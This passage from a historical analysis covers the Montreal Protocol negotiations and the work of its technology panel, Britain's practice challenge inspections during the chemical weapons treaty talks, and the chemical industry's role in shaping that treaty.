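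This basket made the treaty much easier to accept because negotiators could leave each government to decide which uses were essential. In Washington, the Commerce and Defense departments had wanted an exception for CFC-113, and the basket gave them most of what they needed without one. Halons, which are used in fire extinguishers and have ozone-depletion weights of 3 to 10, were only frozen. They were also in a separate group, so a country could not use more CFCs by giving up halons.

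The weights were model estimates, and the parties expected to revise them. But the estimates had immediate commercial consequences, because the negotiators left out chemicals with low weights. Manufacturers already sold one of these, HCFC-22, a close relative of the CFCs.

### Haas and his critics

Peter Haas attributed much of the result to an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and like-minded officials. He argued that its members gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write their policies. They persuaded individuals and also gained control of some decision-making channels. In his account, their most important success was with the American government and DuPont, the largest CFC producer. Once those two had changed their positions, other governments and companies faced a different situation, whether or not any scientist had persuaded them.

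This claim is subtler than saying that scientists convinced the world, and it fits the timing. But it is hard to test, because American pressure would look much the same if Washington had acted for commercial reasons. Haas relied on UNEP and State Department files and on more than 35 interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, where UNEP has its headquarters. The interviews took place between 1988 and 1990, when the treaty was already famous and participants had reason to remember having supported it. None took place in West Germany or Japan, which both reconsidered their positions in 1987.

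DuPont's behaviour after Montreal is the best evidence for Haas's argument. In March 1988 an international panel led by NASA reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont promised to stop making CFCs, although the protocol required only a 50 percent cut, and not for another decade. Neither the treaty nor the market had changed much in those nine days. But DuPont made this promise six months after the signing, so it is better evidence of why governments later strengthened the treaty than of how they reached it.

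The Montreal participant list offers a weak test of whether delegations with scientists took stronger positions. Canada and New Zealand, which favoured deep cuts, each listed someone from a scientific service, but so did Italy and the Soviet Union, which were much less keen on cuts. Norway and Sweden, among the earliest supporters of controls, listed no one from such a service. The sample is tiny, and scientists may have done their work at home, but having one in the delegation evidently did not determine a country's policy.

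Haas also noted a non-scientific cause of Europe's movement toward stricter controls in 1987. The European Community first worked out its positions in a committee of the past, present and future chairs of its environment ministers' meetings, and the chair changed every six months. When Britain was no longer one of the three, the committee could support stricter controls, although Britain could still block them among the full membership.

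In *Ozone Discourses* (1994), the political scientist Karen Litfin disputed the idea that policy followed from a scientific consensus. Litfin argued that the evidence allowed several policies, and that the people who carried it to ministers, whom Litfin called knowledge brokers, had great influence because they chose how to frame it. EPA staff, for example, shifted attention from predicted ozone loss, which varied from model to model, to the amount of chlorine building up in the air. They estimated that just keeping CFC concentrations at their existing level would require a cut in emissions of about 85 percent. This made a freeze on emissions sound reckless, even though scientists had discovered nothing new.

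Litfin's account fits better with what scientists did not know in September 1987. They had not yet explained the Antarctic ozone hole, and the negotiators formally left it out of their discussions. The expedition that tied the hole to chlorine announced its first results two weeks after the signing. No model pointed to a 50 percent cut, which was a compromise between the American and European positions. The White House science office had looked at the same uncertainties as the EPA and concluded that the government should wait.

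Haas's and Litfin's accounts are closer than they first appear, since Haas's community included officials as well as researchers, and officials were the main brokers. They differ on what would have happened if other people had presented the same science. Litfin would expect a weaker treaty, which is plausible because the automatic second cut was nearly defeated in Washington. But brokers need findings that rivals cannot easily discredit, and the joint assessment and the Würzburg comparison provided them.

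### The companies that made the substitutes

Chemical companies, unlike any government delegation, had the ability to replace CFCs. Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* called this "technological power". Governments never seriously considered researching substitutes themselves, so their sense of how fast they could cut CFCs came largely from the companies they were regulating.

DuPont broke with the rest of the industry in 1986 by supporting an international cap on the growth of CFC emissions. It had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the second half of the 1970s and restarted that research in 1986. Many observers suspected that the company wanted a treaty to create a market it could enter first. Atochem, whose employee was in the French delegation, opposed the treaty until the end of the talks. The delegation list does not show what advice he gave.

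Commercial interests explain why American industry stopped fighting a treaty better than they explain the treaty's terms. DuPont had endorsed a cap on growth, and within months the State Department was asking for cuts of perhaps 95 percent. The best substitutes were also not ready. According to Falkner, forecasts from 1988 put commercial-scale production of HFC-134a, a refrigerant without chlorine, no earlier than 1993. A year later DuPont announced that it would start by the end of 1990. The treaty seems to have done at least as much to speed up the development of substitutes as they did to make the treaty possible.

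After Montreal the producers' influence is easier to trace. In late 1987 and early 1988, thirteen of them set up joint programmes to test the safety of CFC alternatives, while competing fiercely to sell them. DuPont, Atochem and Italy's Montedison expanded production of HCFCs, which damage ozone less than CFCs do, and also developed HFCs. Britain's ICI added no HCFC capacity and moved faster to HFCs. Falkner linked these choices to a near reversal of governments' roles in the talks. By the early 1990s European governments, except France, were pressing for an early end to some transitional chemicals, and the United States was resisting.

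The British and French positions closely match their national producers' plans, but Italy's does not, since Montedison had chosen the same strategy as Atochem. Most European governments had no large producer to protect. Company strategy was probably one strong influence among several, even in the period when the case for it is strongest.

Users of chemicals could also slow the treaty down. The sociologist Brian Gareau, in *From Precaution to Profit* (2013), studied methyl bromide, a soil fumigant that richer countries had agreed to give up by 2005. American strawberry growers, with their government's support, won repeated exemptions by disputing whether the alternatives were technically and economically adequate. These technical arguments delayed the phase-out because anyone who wanted an exemption could always ask for more proof.

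A separate exemption still allows methyl bromide to be used against pests in cargo before shipment or in quarantine. In July 2026 the protocol's own experts reported that concentrations of the gas in the air had stopped falling because these uses continued, despite safe and effective alternatives. Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that covers environmental talks, gives this account in *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Parties* (2026).

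### One panel for every party

The negotiators in Montreal expected the science to change, so they required the parties to review the controls at least every four years from 1990, with advice from expert panels. Four panels, on science, environmental effects, technology and economics, reported in 1989. The technology panel concluded that countries could eliminate nearly all use of the five CFCs by 2000. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to end their use by 2000. They also extended the controls to ten more CFCs and two other chemicals, and set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs.

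The technology and economics panels then merged into the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), which still advises the parties. A government without chemists could now ask TEAP whether a factory could manage without a solvent, instead of relying on foreign delegations or industry observers as it had to in 1987.

TEAP draws on more than 150 volunteers, most of them in five technical committees that cover refrigeration, foams, fire suppression, methyl bromide, and medical and chemical uses. Governments nominate people, and the annual meeting of the parties appoints the panel's members, including the committees' co-chairs. The co-chairs choose their committees' other members in consultation with the panel. Governments are supposed to check a published table of missing skills before nominating anyone, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for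 the attention of the Thirty-Eighth* (2026), a briefing note by the treaty's staff.

The parties decide what the panel studies and are free to ignore its findings. In November 2025 they asked it how much the fund would need for 2027 to 2029, and it estimated between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion. Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States wanted the estimate based on actual consumption instead of the maximum the treaty allowed, and an American delegate called the scenarios "maximalist". China, Indonesia and others wanted the fund to match the needs the panel had identified. The Ozone Secretariat reported in November 2026 that the parties had settled on $695 million, little more than half of the panel's lowest figure. Nearly half of the $695 million was left over from earlier years.

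Delegations can also put expert findings in a draft decision and then make them less specific. TEAP and the protocol's scientific panel reported in 2025 that emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, exceeded what reports and estimates could explain by 9.6 to 13.3 thousand tonnes. One delegation wanted more detail about the discrepancy in eastern China, but others objected to naming a region and the reference was removed, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025).

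A panel of this kind inevitably has conflicts of interest, because many of the people who know most about refrigerants work for companies that make or use them. The parties adopted a code of conduct in 1996 and replaced its disclosure provisions in 2006 in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVIII/19*. Under the parties' 2012 revision, members serve as individuals and may not take instructions from governments or companies. They must declare their business and financial interests and who pays for their participation, and they may have to withdraw from discussions in which they have a conflict.

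The rules let industry experts take part but require them to disclose their interests. A ban would remove much of the knowledge for which the parties created the panel. But disclosure helps only if delegates read the declarations and can judge what they mean, which is hardest for the small delegations that rely on the panel most. In November 2025 Kuwait still warned against conflicts of interest and bias in the task force that was about to prepare the funding estimate.

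### The argument over TEAP's organisation

In 2023 the parties asked TEAP to propose new ways of organising its work, a subject that a British delegate traced back to 2010. They discussed the panel's options in July 2025, and that November an informal group decided that the time was not right to restructure. The main practical issue was the committee on medical and chemical uses, which had to cover both asthma inhalers and industrial chemicals. Its 40 members already worked in two subcommittees. Britain and the European Union wanted to split it into two committees, while TEAP preferred to make the subcommittees formal.

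In July 2026 Senegal asked for more members from developing countries, especially in Africa, on the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), and for mentoring and regular renewal. Saudi Arabia insisted on seats for very hot countries, where some substitute refrigerants perform worse. Australia objected to senior experts sitting on the panel and its committees at the same time. The United States said that reorganisation should keep the panel "fit for purpose" and questioned how the panel had consulted its own committees. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, TEAP admitted in reply that asking the committees whether they should be restructured might have produced biased answers.

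Money and time were short as well. TEAP's members are unpaid, but they meet online at least once a month and in person three times a year, and some co-chairs meet every week. The secretariat covers travel for experts from developing countries, but those from richer countries usually need their government or employer to pay, and many struggle to get the money. The terms of nine panel members, including two co-chairs, were due to expire at the end of 2026. The secretariat warned that, without changes, the protocol's trust fund would fall below its required reserve by 2031.

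The parties finally acted in Kigali in November 2026. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they restructured the medical and chemicals committee, limited the foams and methyl bromide committees to reporting every two years unless parties need more, and cut back some in-person meetings. TEAP will also present its progress report online. This change may matter most to delegations with no specialists of their own. In Bangkok that July, delegates from Cuba, Lesotho and Micronesia had used the question session to establish that the funding estimates for low-consuming countries left little room for anything beyond fixed costs and training.

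## Trial inspections and the chemical weapons talks, 1984–1993

Governments could check compliance with the ozone treaty mostly from production and trade figures. A ban on chemical weapons needed inspectors, because a state can keep nerve gas in almost any secure building, and its most closely guarded buildings are obvious hiding places. While diplomats in Geneva argued over how much access inspectors should have, the British government held practice inspections at six of its own sites, including an air force base that stored nuclear weapons, and presented the results to the other delegations.

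The negotiators could copy little from older treaties. The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war but allowed states to make and store them. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention also banned possession, with fairly simple machinery. As Bernauer (1990) explained in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide to the talks for the UN's disarmament research institute, the United States and Britain in particular would not accept such a simple agreement for chemical weapons. Armies had used these weapons repeatedly and considered them more valuable than biological weapons.

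Routine inspections could cover the factories and depots that governments declared. For undeclared sites, the negotiators needed challenge inspections, which one treaty party can demand at another party's site at short notice. The site might be a chemical plant, but it could also be a nuclear missile factory or a military command post. If governments could refuse inspectors at these sensitive military sites, a cheating state could hide chemical weapons there, but if they had to admit them, a rival could invent a chemical suspicion to get a look at nuclear secrets.

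### The Geneva talks and the rolling text

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva had 40 member states in 1989, including the five nuclear powers. They sat in a Western group, a Socialist group and a neutral and non-aligned group, with China outside all three. Another 28 states attended as observers. The conference decided by consensus, so a text passed only if no member objected. It met for about six months a year.

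Until 1980 the members discussed chemical weapons only in full meetings. They then set up a working group, which became the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons in 1984. Its mandate covered the whole treaty "except for its final drafting", a phrase that most delegations wanted to delete. The United States in particular resisted this change.

The committee divided its work among smaller groups. In 1989 it had five, on verification, legal and political questions, institutions, technical issues and the transition period. By 1991 it had three, and a Polish diplomat chaired the one that handled verification, including challenge inspections. Specialists also had their own technical group, led by the Finnish chemist Marjatta Rautio, which worked on laboratories and analytical data.

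All of them worked on one document, the "rolling text", a non-binding draft of the treaty that the committee updated after each session. Agreed wording appeared in plain text. Disputed wording could go in brackets, with reservations in footnotes, so two competing deadlines could both stay in the draft until a delegation gave way. A new idea usually began in an informal paper, and might then move to an appendix of documents for further work and from there into the draft treaty. Each step into the committee's report needed consensus, which made progress slow, but the format let delegations record what they had settled without giving up their objections to the rest.

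At the end of 1989 the draft treaty still had no agreed rules on challenge inspections. The committee had only attached to its report three documents describing the state of the debate.

### The American proposal and the last word

The structure of the rolling text came from a complete draft treaty that George Bush, then vice president, took to Geneva in 1984. The draft would have let inspectors go anywhere at any time, and governments could not have refused them entry to their own sites, including military ones. Smithson wrote in *Still Rudderless*, a later critique of how governments carried out the treaty, that the proposal "truly shocked" other states. Until then, governments had checked arms control agreements with satellites and other intelligence, and the two superpowers had not yet exchanged even routine inspections.

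Under the American draft, a panel of five states would decide whether an inspection request could go ahead: the United States, the Soviet Union, and one country each from the Western, Socialist and neutral groups. Delegations from every group disliked this. With two countries on each side of the Cold War, the neutral member would often have had to cast the deciding vote.

The Socialist states rejected the inspections themselves and argued that the challenged government must have the last word. In 1986 Britain suggested a compromise that would let a government, in exceptional cases, offer an alternative to full access, such as opening part of a building or allowing sampling around the edge of a site. The United States did not support the idea. CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations* lists a February 1987 report in *The Times* headlined "Britain sets aside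 US criticism in bid for chemical weapons ban".

In the second half of 1987 the Soviet Union accepted mandatory inspections at all sites, going further than Britain had. The United States had probably risked little by demanding such inspections while the Soviet Union refused them, but now American bases would have to admit inspectors too. By the end of 1989, according to Bernauer, American negotiators were themselves proposing "managed access", rules that let inspectors check compliance while the host country covers or limits access to whatever is secret and irrelevant to compliance.

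The remaining question was what should happen if the host offered an alternative to full access and the two sides could not agree on it within 24 hours. Most Western and Socialist governments thought full access should follow. China and India leaned toward letting the inspectors decide, and some other non-aligned states wanted to refer the dispute to the treaty's future governing board, the Executive Council. China and several of the non-aligned states had doubts about challenge inspections in general but did not explain them in detail. Bernauer guessed that they were worried about industry, the military or a hostile neighbour.

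### Six inspections at British government sites

Delegations could argue indefinitely about alternatives to full access, because nobody knew what would happen when an inspection team reached the door of a nuclear weapons building. The Ministry of Defence, working with the Foreign Office, spent two years running "practice challenge inspections" to find out. According to Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament, the defence minister Archie Hamilton said the inspections were meant to test whether Britain could prove its compliance while protecting legitimate secrets, especially at sensitive sites, and to draw lessons for the talks. Because the ministry with the most secrets to protect ran the inspections itself, its officials found it harder to dismiss the results.

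Graham Cooper, technical adviser to the British delegation, described the trials in the newsletter of a Harvard and Sussex research programme. Cooper (1990) wrote in *Inspections on Request* that the hosts of the early trials revealed as little as possible and the inspectors had to fight for access "inch by inch". Sometimes the inspectors won entry to a building after a long argument and found it empty. They then became more suspicious and demanded more access, so the hosts' caution put their real secrets at greater risk.

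The British teams then tried a method they called random selective access. At a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons, the hosts let the inspectors choose and enter 20 percent of the storage bunkers visible in the secure area, rather than bargaining over each one. The inspectors waited while staff covered visually sensitive features in the chosen bunkers, some of which held nuclear weapons. Staff were checked going in and out to make sure they removed nothing.

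Cooper thought the method had three advantages. It gave the initiative to the inspectors, it kept them from learning what all the bunkers held, and it showed that no bunker was likely to contain chemical weapons, since the hosts could not have predicted the choice.

The second site, where Britain designed, developed and produced components for nuclear weapons, was harder, and one building was especially sensitive. The hosts divided that building into some forty zones, which did not all follow the internal walls, and let the inspectors choose up to 20 percent of them. In the chosen zones, staff shrouded only objects or areas that they considered too small to hide anything relevant to the treaty. They divided a few very sensitive zones into sub-zones and let the inspectors choose among those. Although one inspector was a nuclear scientist, the team could not, according to Cooper, work out the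 building's purpose or the quantities of material in it.

Staff could also lock papers in safes, log off computers, switch off displays that showed data, and watch what they said. Cooper thought this last precaution was the easiest to overlook. At the time of the air force trial, the inspectors had no portable equipment for checking a weapon's contents without opening it. According to Hansard (1990), the Ministry of Defence was evaluating X-rays, ultrasound and neutron analysis for this purpose in January 1990.

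None of this worked unless officials had decided in advance, for each site, the smallest part of a missile, aircraft or room that they needed to hide. They could then start with a more restrictive offer and relax it step by step to that limit. Hosts who had not prepared would tend to refuse everything, which had gone wrong in the early trials.

John Walker of the Foreign Office later told a workshop that in some trials the inspectors became suspicious when the hosts seemed too eager to help, because they felt they were being led. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, also recorded Walker's main conclusion that no building is so sensitive that a host cannot provide some form of access. That would have been only an opinion in 1986, but after the trials British officials could point to a nuclear weapons building that inspectors had entered.

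### Eight zones out of forty

The chance that a random search finds hidden chemical weapons depends on how much a cheating host has hidden and how widely it is spread. Suppose the inspectors choose 8 of 40 zones at random and would recognise a chemical weapon in any zone they enter. If the host has hidden material in one zone, they have an 8 in 40, or 20 percent, chance of finding it.

If the material is in three zones, the inspectors miss it only if all three are among the 32 they don't visit. The chance of that is 32/40 × 31/39 × 30/38, or about 50 percent, so they find something about half the time. With five zones, multiplying by 29/37 and 28/36 lowers the chance of a miss to about 31 percent, so they find something about 69 percent of the time. With ten zones, they find something about 92 percent of the time.

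Cooper wrote that the free choice of zones "to all intents and purposes precluded" the presence of chemical weapons items in any of them. That is too strong for a small quantity in one room, which inspectors would miss four times out of five. It is more reasonable for a stockpile large enough to matter in a war, because shells and bulk agent take up space. A one-in-five chance of public exposure might well be enough to deter a government, too. A second inspection with a new random choice would raise the chance of finding material in a single zone to 36 percent, if the host had not moved it.

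The hosts drew the zones, however, and how they drew them could greatly change the chance of detection. Material that fills five small zones might fit inside one large one, and the chance of finding it would then fall from 69 percent to 20 percent. If the inspectors could enter only a fifth of the sub-zones within a chosen zone, they would find an object in a single sub-zone 4 percent of the time. A fair version of the method therefore needs zones of similar size, or must give the inspectors a say in how the hosts draw them.

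Random choice is also an imperfect way to protect secrets, because inspectors can estimate a total from a random sample. An inspector who sees ten of fifty bunkers and counts two weapons in each can estimate that there are about a hundred in all. The shrouds probably did more than the 20 percent limit to hide such numbers, though the limit kept the inspectors from seeing most of the building.

The inspectors and hosts in these national trials also worked for the same government, and Cooper described no case in which the hosts had hidden something for the inspectors to find. The trials therefore showed how to protect a site and keep inspectors reasonably content, but they were much weaker evidence that inspectors would detect cheating.

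### Trials by other governments

Britain reported its first results on 15 June 1989, when the Foreign Office minister William Waldegrave tabled a paper in Geneva. He told Parliament that, as far as the government knew, no other country had yet done such work (Hansard, 1989). The full 25-page analysis, the United Kingdom's *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990), followed in July 1990. Other governments soon reported their own trials. The list below draws mainly on the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1991) and omits trials at chemical and pharmaceutical plants, where the main worry was commercial secrets.

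| Date of report | Governments | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| June 1989 | Britain | First results from military sites |
| July 1990 | Britain | Analysis of all six trials at government sites |
| August 1990 | France | Army ammunition depot |
| January 1991 | Canada and the Netherlands | One joint trial |
| February 1991 | Germany and Britain | Two joint trials |
| February 1991 | France | Second trial |
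| August 1991 | Poland and the Soviet Union | One joint trial |
| August 1991 | United States | Third and fourth national exercises |
| August 1991 | Germany | One international trial |
| June 1992 | Spain | One trial |

The French trial took place on 6 and 7 June 1990 at a depot that French officials called "not particularly sensitive". Participants could practise the arrival of a team and the search of a storage site, but the trial could hardly test the problem the British had faced at a nuclear weapons building. The French delegation concluded that more trials were necessary.

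The joint trials removed one weakness of the British programme by bringing in foreign officials, who had less reason to go easy on the hosts. The Canadian-Dutch and German-British trials were between allies that already shared many military secrets. The Polish-Soviet trial was also between allies, but it was politically more striking because both governments had belonged to the group that rejected mandatory inspections until 1987. In August 1990, American and Soviet negotiators reached a preliminary agreement to carry out two trials on each other's territory, which would have been a much harder test.

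Bernauer had named Brazil and India among the non-aligned states reluctant to accept challenge inspections, but both had conducted trial inspections by 2002. Tucker pointed out that the exercises up to then had all used teams of about ten people, while a real inspection of a large military or industrial site could need many more. The workshop's fictional case assumed thirty inspectors for a chemical complex of about 700 acres, and they could not travel there together because commercial flights did not have enough seats.

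### Washington changes its position

The British papers did not lead to an agreement by themselves. In August 1990, a month after the full analysis appeared, the committee's Swedish chairman reported that his consultations on challenge inspections were still inconclusive. Delegations had agreed to call them "inspections on request", a softer name that was not used in the final text. In late January 1991 *The Guardian* reported that the talks were likely to stay deadlocked.

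On 13 May 1991 George Bush, now president, renounced the use of chemical weapons for any reason and said he had instructed the negotiating team in Geneva to carry out his decisions at the session that began the next day (Bush 1991, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). The United States also dropped its demand to keep a small stockpile after the treaty took effect. It had wanted the stockpile so that it could retaliate against a state outside the treaty, and only the Soviet Union had supported the idea.

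The change on inspections was less explicit. *International Chemical-Arms Ban Draws Closer*, published in The Christian Science Monitor that week, reported that the government had not officially abandoned "anywhere, anytime" inspections. But people following the talks saw signs that it was moving toward a compromise, possibly the British approach of shrouding equipment and letting inspectors into randomly chosen sections of a building. The newspaper's description matches the method Cooper had written about five months earlier.

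The new instructions seem to have affected the talks quickly that summer. On 20 June the conference changed the committee's mandate to include a ban on use and a target of final agreement by 1992. On 15 July the United States proposed a full text on challenge inspections, which Britain, Japan and Australia co-sponsored. Ten days later a British member of Parliament, Harry Cohen, asked whether the government still supported inspections "anytime, anywhere, without right of refusal". The Foreign Office minister Douglas Hogg replied that "intrusive" challenge inspections would be essential, but did not repeat Cohen's words (Hansard, 1991).

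The argument continued after the four-nation text. GAO's *Arms Control* (1991), published at the end of September, still listed the conduct of challenge inspections among the unresolved issues.

### The rules of 1992

By June 1992 the committee had settled most of the treaty, and it asked its chairman to produce a complete draft. Where there was still no consensus, as on some details of challenge inspections, the chairman wrote a compromise. The Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note* (1992) on that draft set out the rival positions and the chairman's compromises.

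| Issue | Positions in the talks | June 1992 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prepare the site | A few hours; 72 hours; 144 hours; one suggestion of six months | Up to 48 hours normally, up to 120 hours where the host cannot open the requested area sooner |
| Access | Almost unrestricted; full but managed; in exceptional cases only a flight over the site | Full in principle, with managed access to protect unrelated secrets |
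| Stopping a request | No questioning of a request; approval by two thirds of the Executive Council; a block only by consensus | Three quarters of all council members can stop it within 12 hours |
| Observer from the requesting state | A right to send one; no observer | An observer if both states agree |

The council could stop only requests that were frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The draft gave the council 40 members, and blocking an inspection took 30 votes, so any 11 members could keep it going by withholding theirs. Under the American panel of 1984, by contrast, an inspection would have needed approval before it could begin.

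Managed access let hosts protect unrelated secrets, but in exceptional cases they still had to let at least individual inspectors into certain sensitive parts of a site. They also had to make every reasonable effort to show that they were complying. This partly settled the old question of who had the final say over access. The host could limit what inspectors saw, but it would be breaking an obligation if it offered nothing else in return.

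The influence of the British trials is clearest in the finished treaty's Verification Annex, which sets out how inspections work. The annex lists ways for a host to protect sensitive places, including removing sensitive papers from offices, shrouding displays and equipment, logging off computers and switching off devices that show data. It also lists random selective access, under its British name, in which inspectors choose a percentage or number of buildings to inspect and, if necessary, apply the same principle inside them. All these measures are in Cooper's article of December 1990. The drafters may have taken the wording from the British working papers or from another text that drew on them, but it is hard to see where else the method itself came from.

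Delegations reached agreement in September 1992, and the treaty opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993, according to SIPRI's fact sheet *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997). It took effect in April 1997. Over the next five years no government asked for a challenge inspection, although the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty. Tucker listed political considerations, the protection of intelligence sources and fear of a retaliatory request among the factors that would influence any decision to ask for one. Britain kept rehearsing, and Hansard (1999) records that its defence ministry held another exercise that June. The method therefore got governments to adopt a text, but nobody showed in those years that it would work against a state with something to hide.

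### The trials, the Gulf War and the end of the Cold War

The British trials cannot explain the largest single concession in the talks, the Soviet Union's acceptance of mandatory inspections in 1987, which came before Britain had any results to report. Moss (2001), in *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*, a doctoral thesis that drew on interviews with former negotiators, argued that political change in the Soviet Union shaped the outcome more than the general wish for compromise in Geneva. Walker (2022), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making*, agreed that the end of the Cold War had helped, though only "in part". Walker did not mention the trials in that article, although he had worked in the Foreign Office's arms control research unit since 1985 and would have had good reason to credit them.

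The easing of tension also gave military officers practical experience of inspections. After the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors began visiting each other's bases in mid-1988, so officers on both sides learned what it was like to host foreign inspectors independently of the British programme. This probably made a challenge inspection seem less alarming by 1991, even to officials who had never read a paper from Geneva. But both governments had listed those sites in advance, so the visits taught little about opening a building that nobody had expected to open.

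The Gulf War is the best explanation for Bush's decision on retaliation. American forces had just defeated an enemy that had chemical weapons without using any themselves, and observers widely took the new policy as a sign that conventional firepower was enough. The timing also fits, since the talks were deadlocked in January and the announcement came in May. But the war does not explain the softer line on inspections. Iraq's government might well cheat, so the obvious lesson would have been to demand more access. If the war had been the only influence, the United States might have given up its stockpile and still insisted on "anywhere, anytime" inspections.

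Something else must have pushed the talks toward managed access, most likely American officials' concern for their own secrets. In Putnam's terms, a treaty had to be acceptable to the defence establishment at home as well as to the other delegations. The idea of limiting access was older than the trials, since Britain had suggested alternatives in 1986 and the Americans had used the phrase "managed access" by 1989. The trials added a procedure that had been used at a nuclear weapons site and evidence that refusing inspectors made matters worse. Governments that wanted a compromise for other reasons could then draft one from experience instead of guessing.

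The order of events supports this limited claim. Britain published its analysis in July 1990, ten months before the American change and a year before the four-nation text. American officials were running trials too, and the third and fourth reports came out in August 1991, shortly after the new proposal. No public American record from those months shows an official dropping an objection because of a British or American trial, so the evidence for influence on Washington is mainly the order of events and the similarity of the methods.

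## Chemical and biotechnology companies and two weapons treaties, 1986–2001

The British trials had shown how a government could let inspectors into a nuclear weapons building without revealing its secrets. But most inspections under a chemical weapons treaty would take place at commercial plants, whose owners also had secrets and could lobby against a treaty that threatened them. Chemical companies helped shape the inspection rules and later defended the treaty in the US Senate. When governments tried to add inspections to the ban on biological weapons, American drug companies objected, and in 2001 the United States rejected the draft agreement after six years of negotiation.

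### Why chemical companies wanted a treaty

Some American chemical companies made poison gas during the First World War, and they lobbied successfully against Senate ratification of the 1925 Geneva Protocol. By the late 1970s the industry had reversed its position. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, explained why in *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Effects on the U.S. Chemical Industry* (1993). Public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange in Vietnam had convinced companies that military work could ruin their reputations. They no longer made chemical weapons, so a ban would not reduce their sales. They also thought they would get a better treaty by taking part instead of waiting for diplomats to finish one.

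The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose 180 members owned more than 90 percent of American production capacity, began supporting the talks in 1978. Its board made that support formal policy in October 1987. Senior executives from ten companies formed a working group that met regularly with government officials. Will Carpenter, a vice president in Monsanto's agricultural business, chaired the group. Kyle Olson set out the industry's view of the draft treaty in a specialist bulletin in 1988.

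European companies had met the negotiators through the Pugwash movement, an international network of scientists. According to Trapp (2012), in *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Pugwash took experts to chemical plants in West Germany, Sweden and the United States in the late 1970s and to others in the 1980s. At its workshops, diplomats could talk with people from industry and universities about subjects that were not yet ready for formal negotiation.

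In September 1989, about 400 delegates from more than 60 countries met in Canberra. The companies represented there had about 95 percent of the world's chemical production capacity. Trade associations from the United States, Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia promised to work with governments toward a global ban on chemical weapons, then set up a forum that met regularly in Geneva to advise the negotiators. Like the producers of ozone-depleting chemicals at the Montreal negotiations, these companies did most of their work outside the national delegations.

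### Four classes of chemical

Factories use nearly all the ingredients of chemical weapons to make ordinary products. Thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint ink, can be turned into mustard gas in one chemical step. A treaty that banned such chemicals would have closed legitimate plants, so the negotiators sorted them into lists, called schedules, according to their danger and commercial use. The lists determined which plants had to report their output and which had to accept routine inspections. The Office of Technology Assessment summarized the rules as follows.

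| Class | Chemicals | Yearly output that requires a report | Yearly output that allows routine inspection | Notice | Longest inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Warfare agents and their last-stage ingredients | 100 grams | 10 kilograms | 24 hours | Set for each site |
| Schedule 2 | Possible agents and other key ingredients | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne | 10 kilograms to 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
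| Schedule 3 | Older agents and ingredients with large commercial uses | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other relevant plants | Most other organic chemicals | 30 or 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

Thiodiglycol is in Schedule 2, so a company must report it above 1 tonne a year and is open to routine inspections above 10 tonnes. Inspectors can arrive with two days' notice and stay for four days. Setting sensible limits required knowing how much of each chemical ordinary factories use. In 1991 Pugwash and the Stockholm research institute SIPRI published a study of thiodiglycol that clarified many of the technical questions.

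The companies had the most influence on the last row of the table. Early drafts concentrated on plants that made the listed chemicals. Most of these were in Western countries, but a government that wanted to cheat could have used another plant with suitable equipment. In June 1991 the American association and its foreign counterparts proposed that every plant capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients be open to random inspection. They had a commercial motive, because including more plants would spread the burden to competitors elsewhere.

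American officials liked the companies' proposal at first, then realized that it would allow routine inspection of sensitive military facilities that made or stored controlled chemicals. They narrowed it, with support from some developing countries that wanted to protect their young chemical industries. The final treaty covered far more plants than the early drafts, though fewer than the companies had proposed.

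### Trade secrets and trials at plants

In return for their support, companies wanted protection for their trade secrets. An inspector from a competitor's country might learn a good deal from a temperature gauge or a supplier's label. The negotiators accepted advance notice, time limits and written agreements about what inspectors could see at particular sites. Companies could also shroud sensitive equipment, as British officials had done at military sites.

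Both governments and companies tested the procedures. In August 1990 Canada reported on a trial at a Merck Frosst drug plant in Quebec, according to the news chronology published with Cooper's article on the British trials. The trial examined how the plant used a controlled chemical and how an inspection would affect confidential business information. The American association carried out seven full trial inspections at chemical plants, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC*, a White House fact sheet from the 1997 ratification campaign. Carpenter said that industry had managed "to bring the diplomats to reality" about what would make the treaty technically sound.

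Carpenter was naturally inclined to praise his own side's work. He also sat on the Office of Technology Assessment's advisory panel, and Olson and a lawyer from the manufacturers' association reviewed the office's report. But the report was not simply an industry brief, as the office concluded that inspections might add only slightly to the existing risk of industrial espionage and that military secrets had been the hardest to protect in the talks.

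The companies' support was also conditional. They wanted the American government to prevent competitors from obtaining their reported data through freedom-of-information requests. They hoped for a simple way to claim compensation if an inspector leaked valuable information, and for looser export controls on trade with other treaty members. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that companies might turn against the treaty if they found the inspections too burdensome.

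### The tear-gas dispute and ratification

The companies had settled many of their worries before governments signed the treaty. American agencies left an argument over tear gas unfinished.

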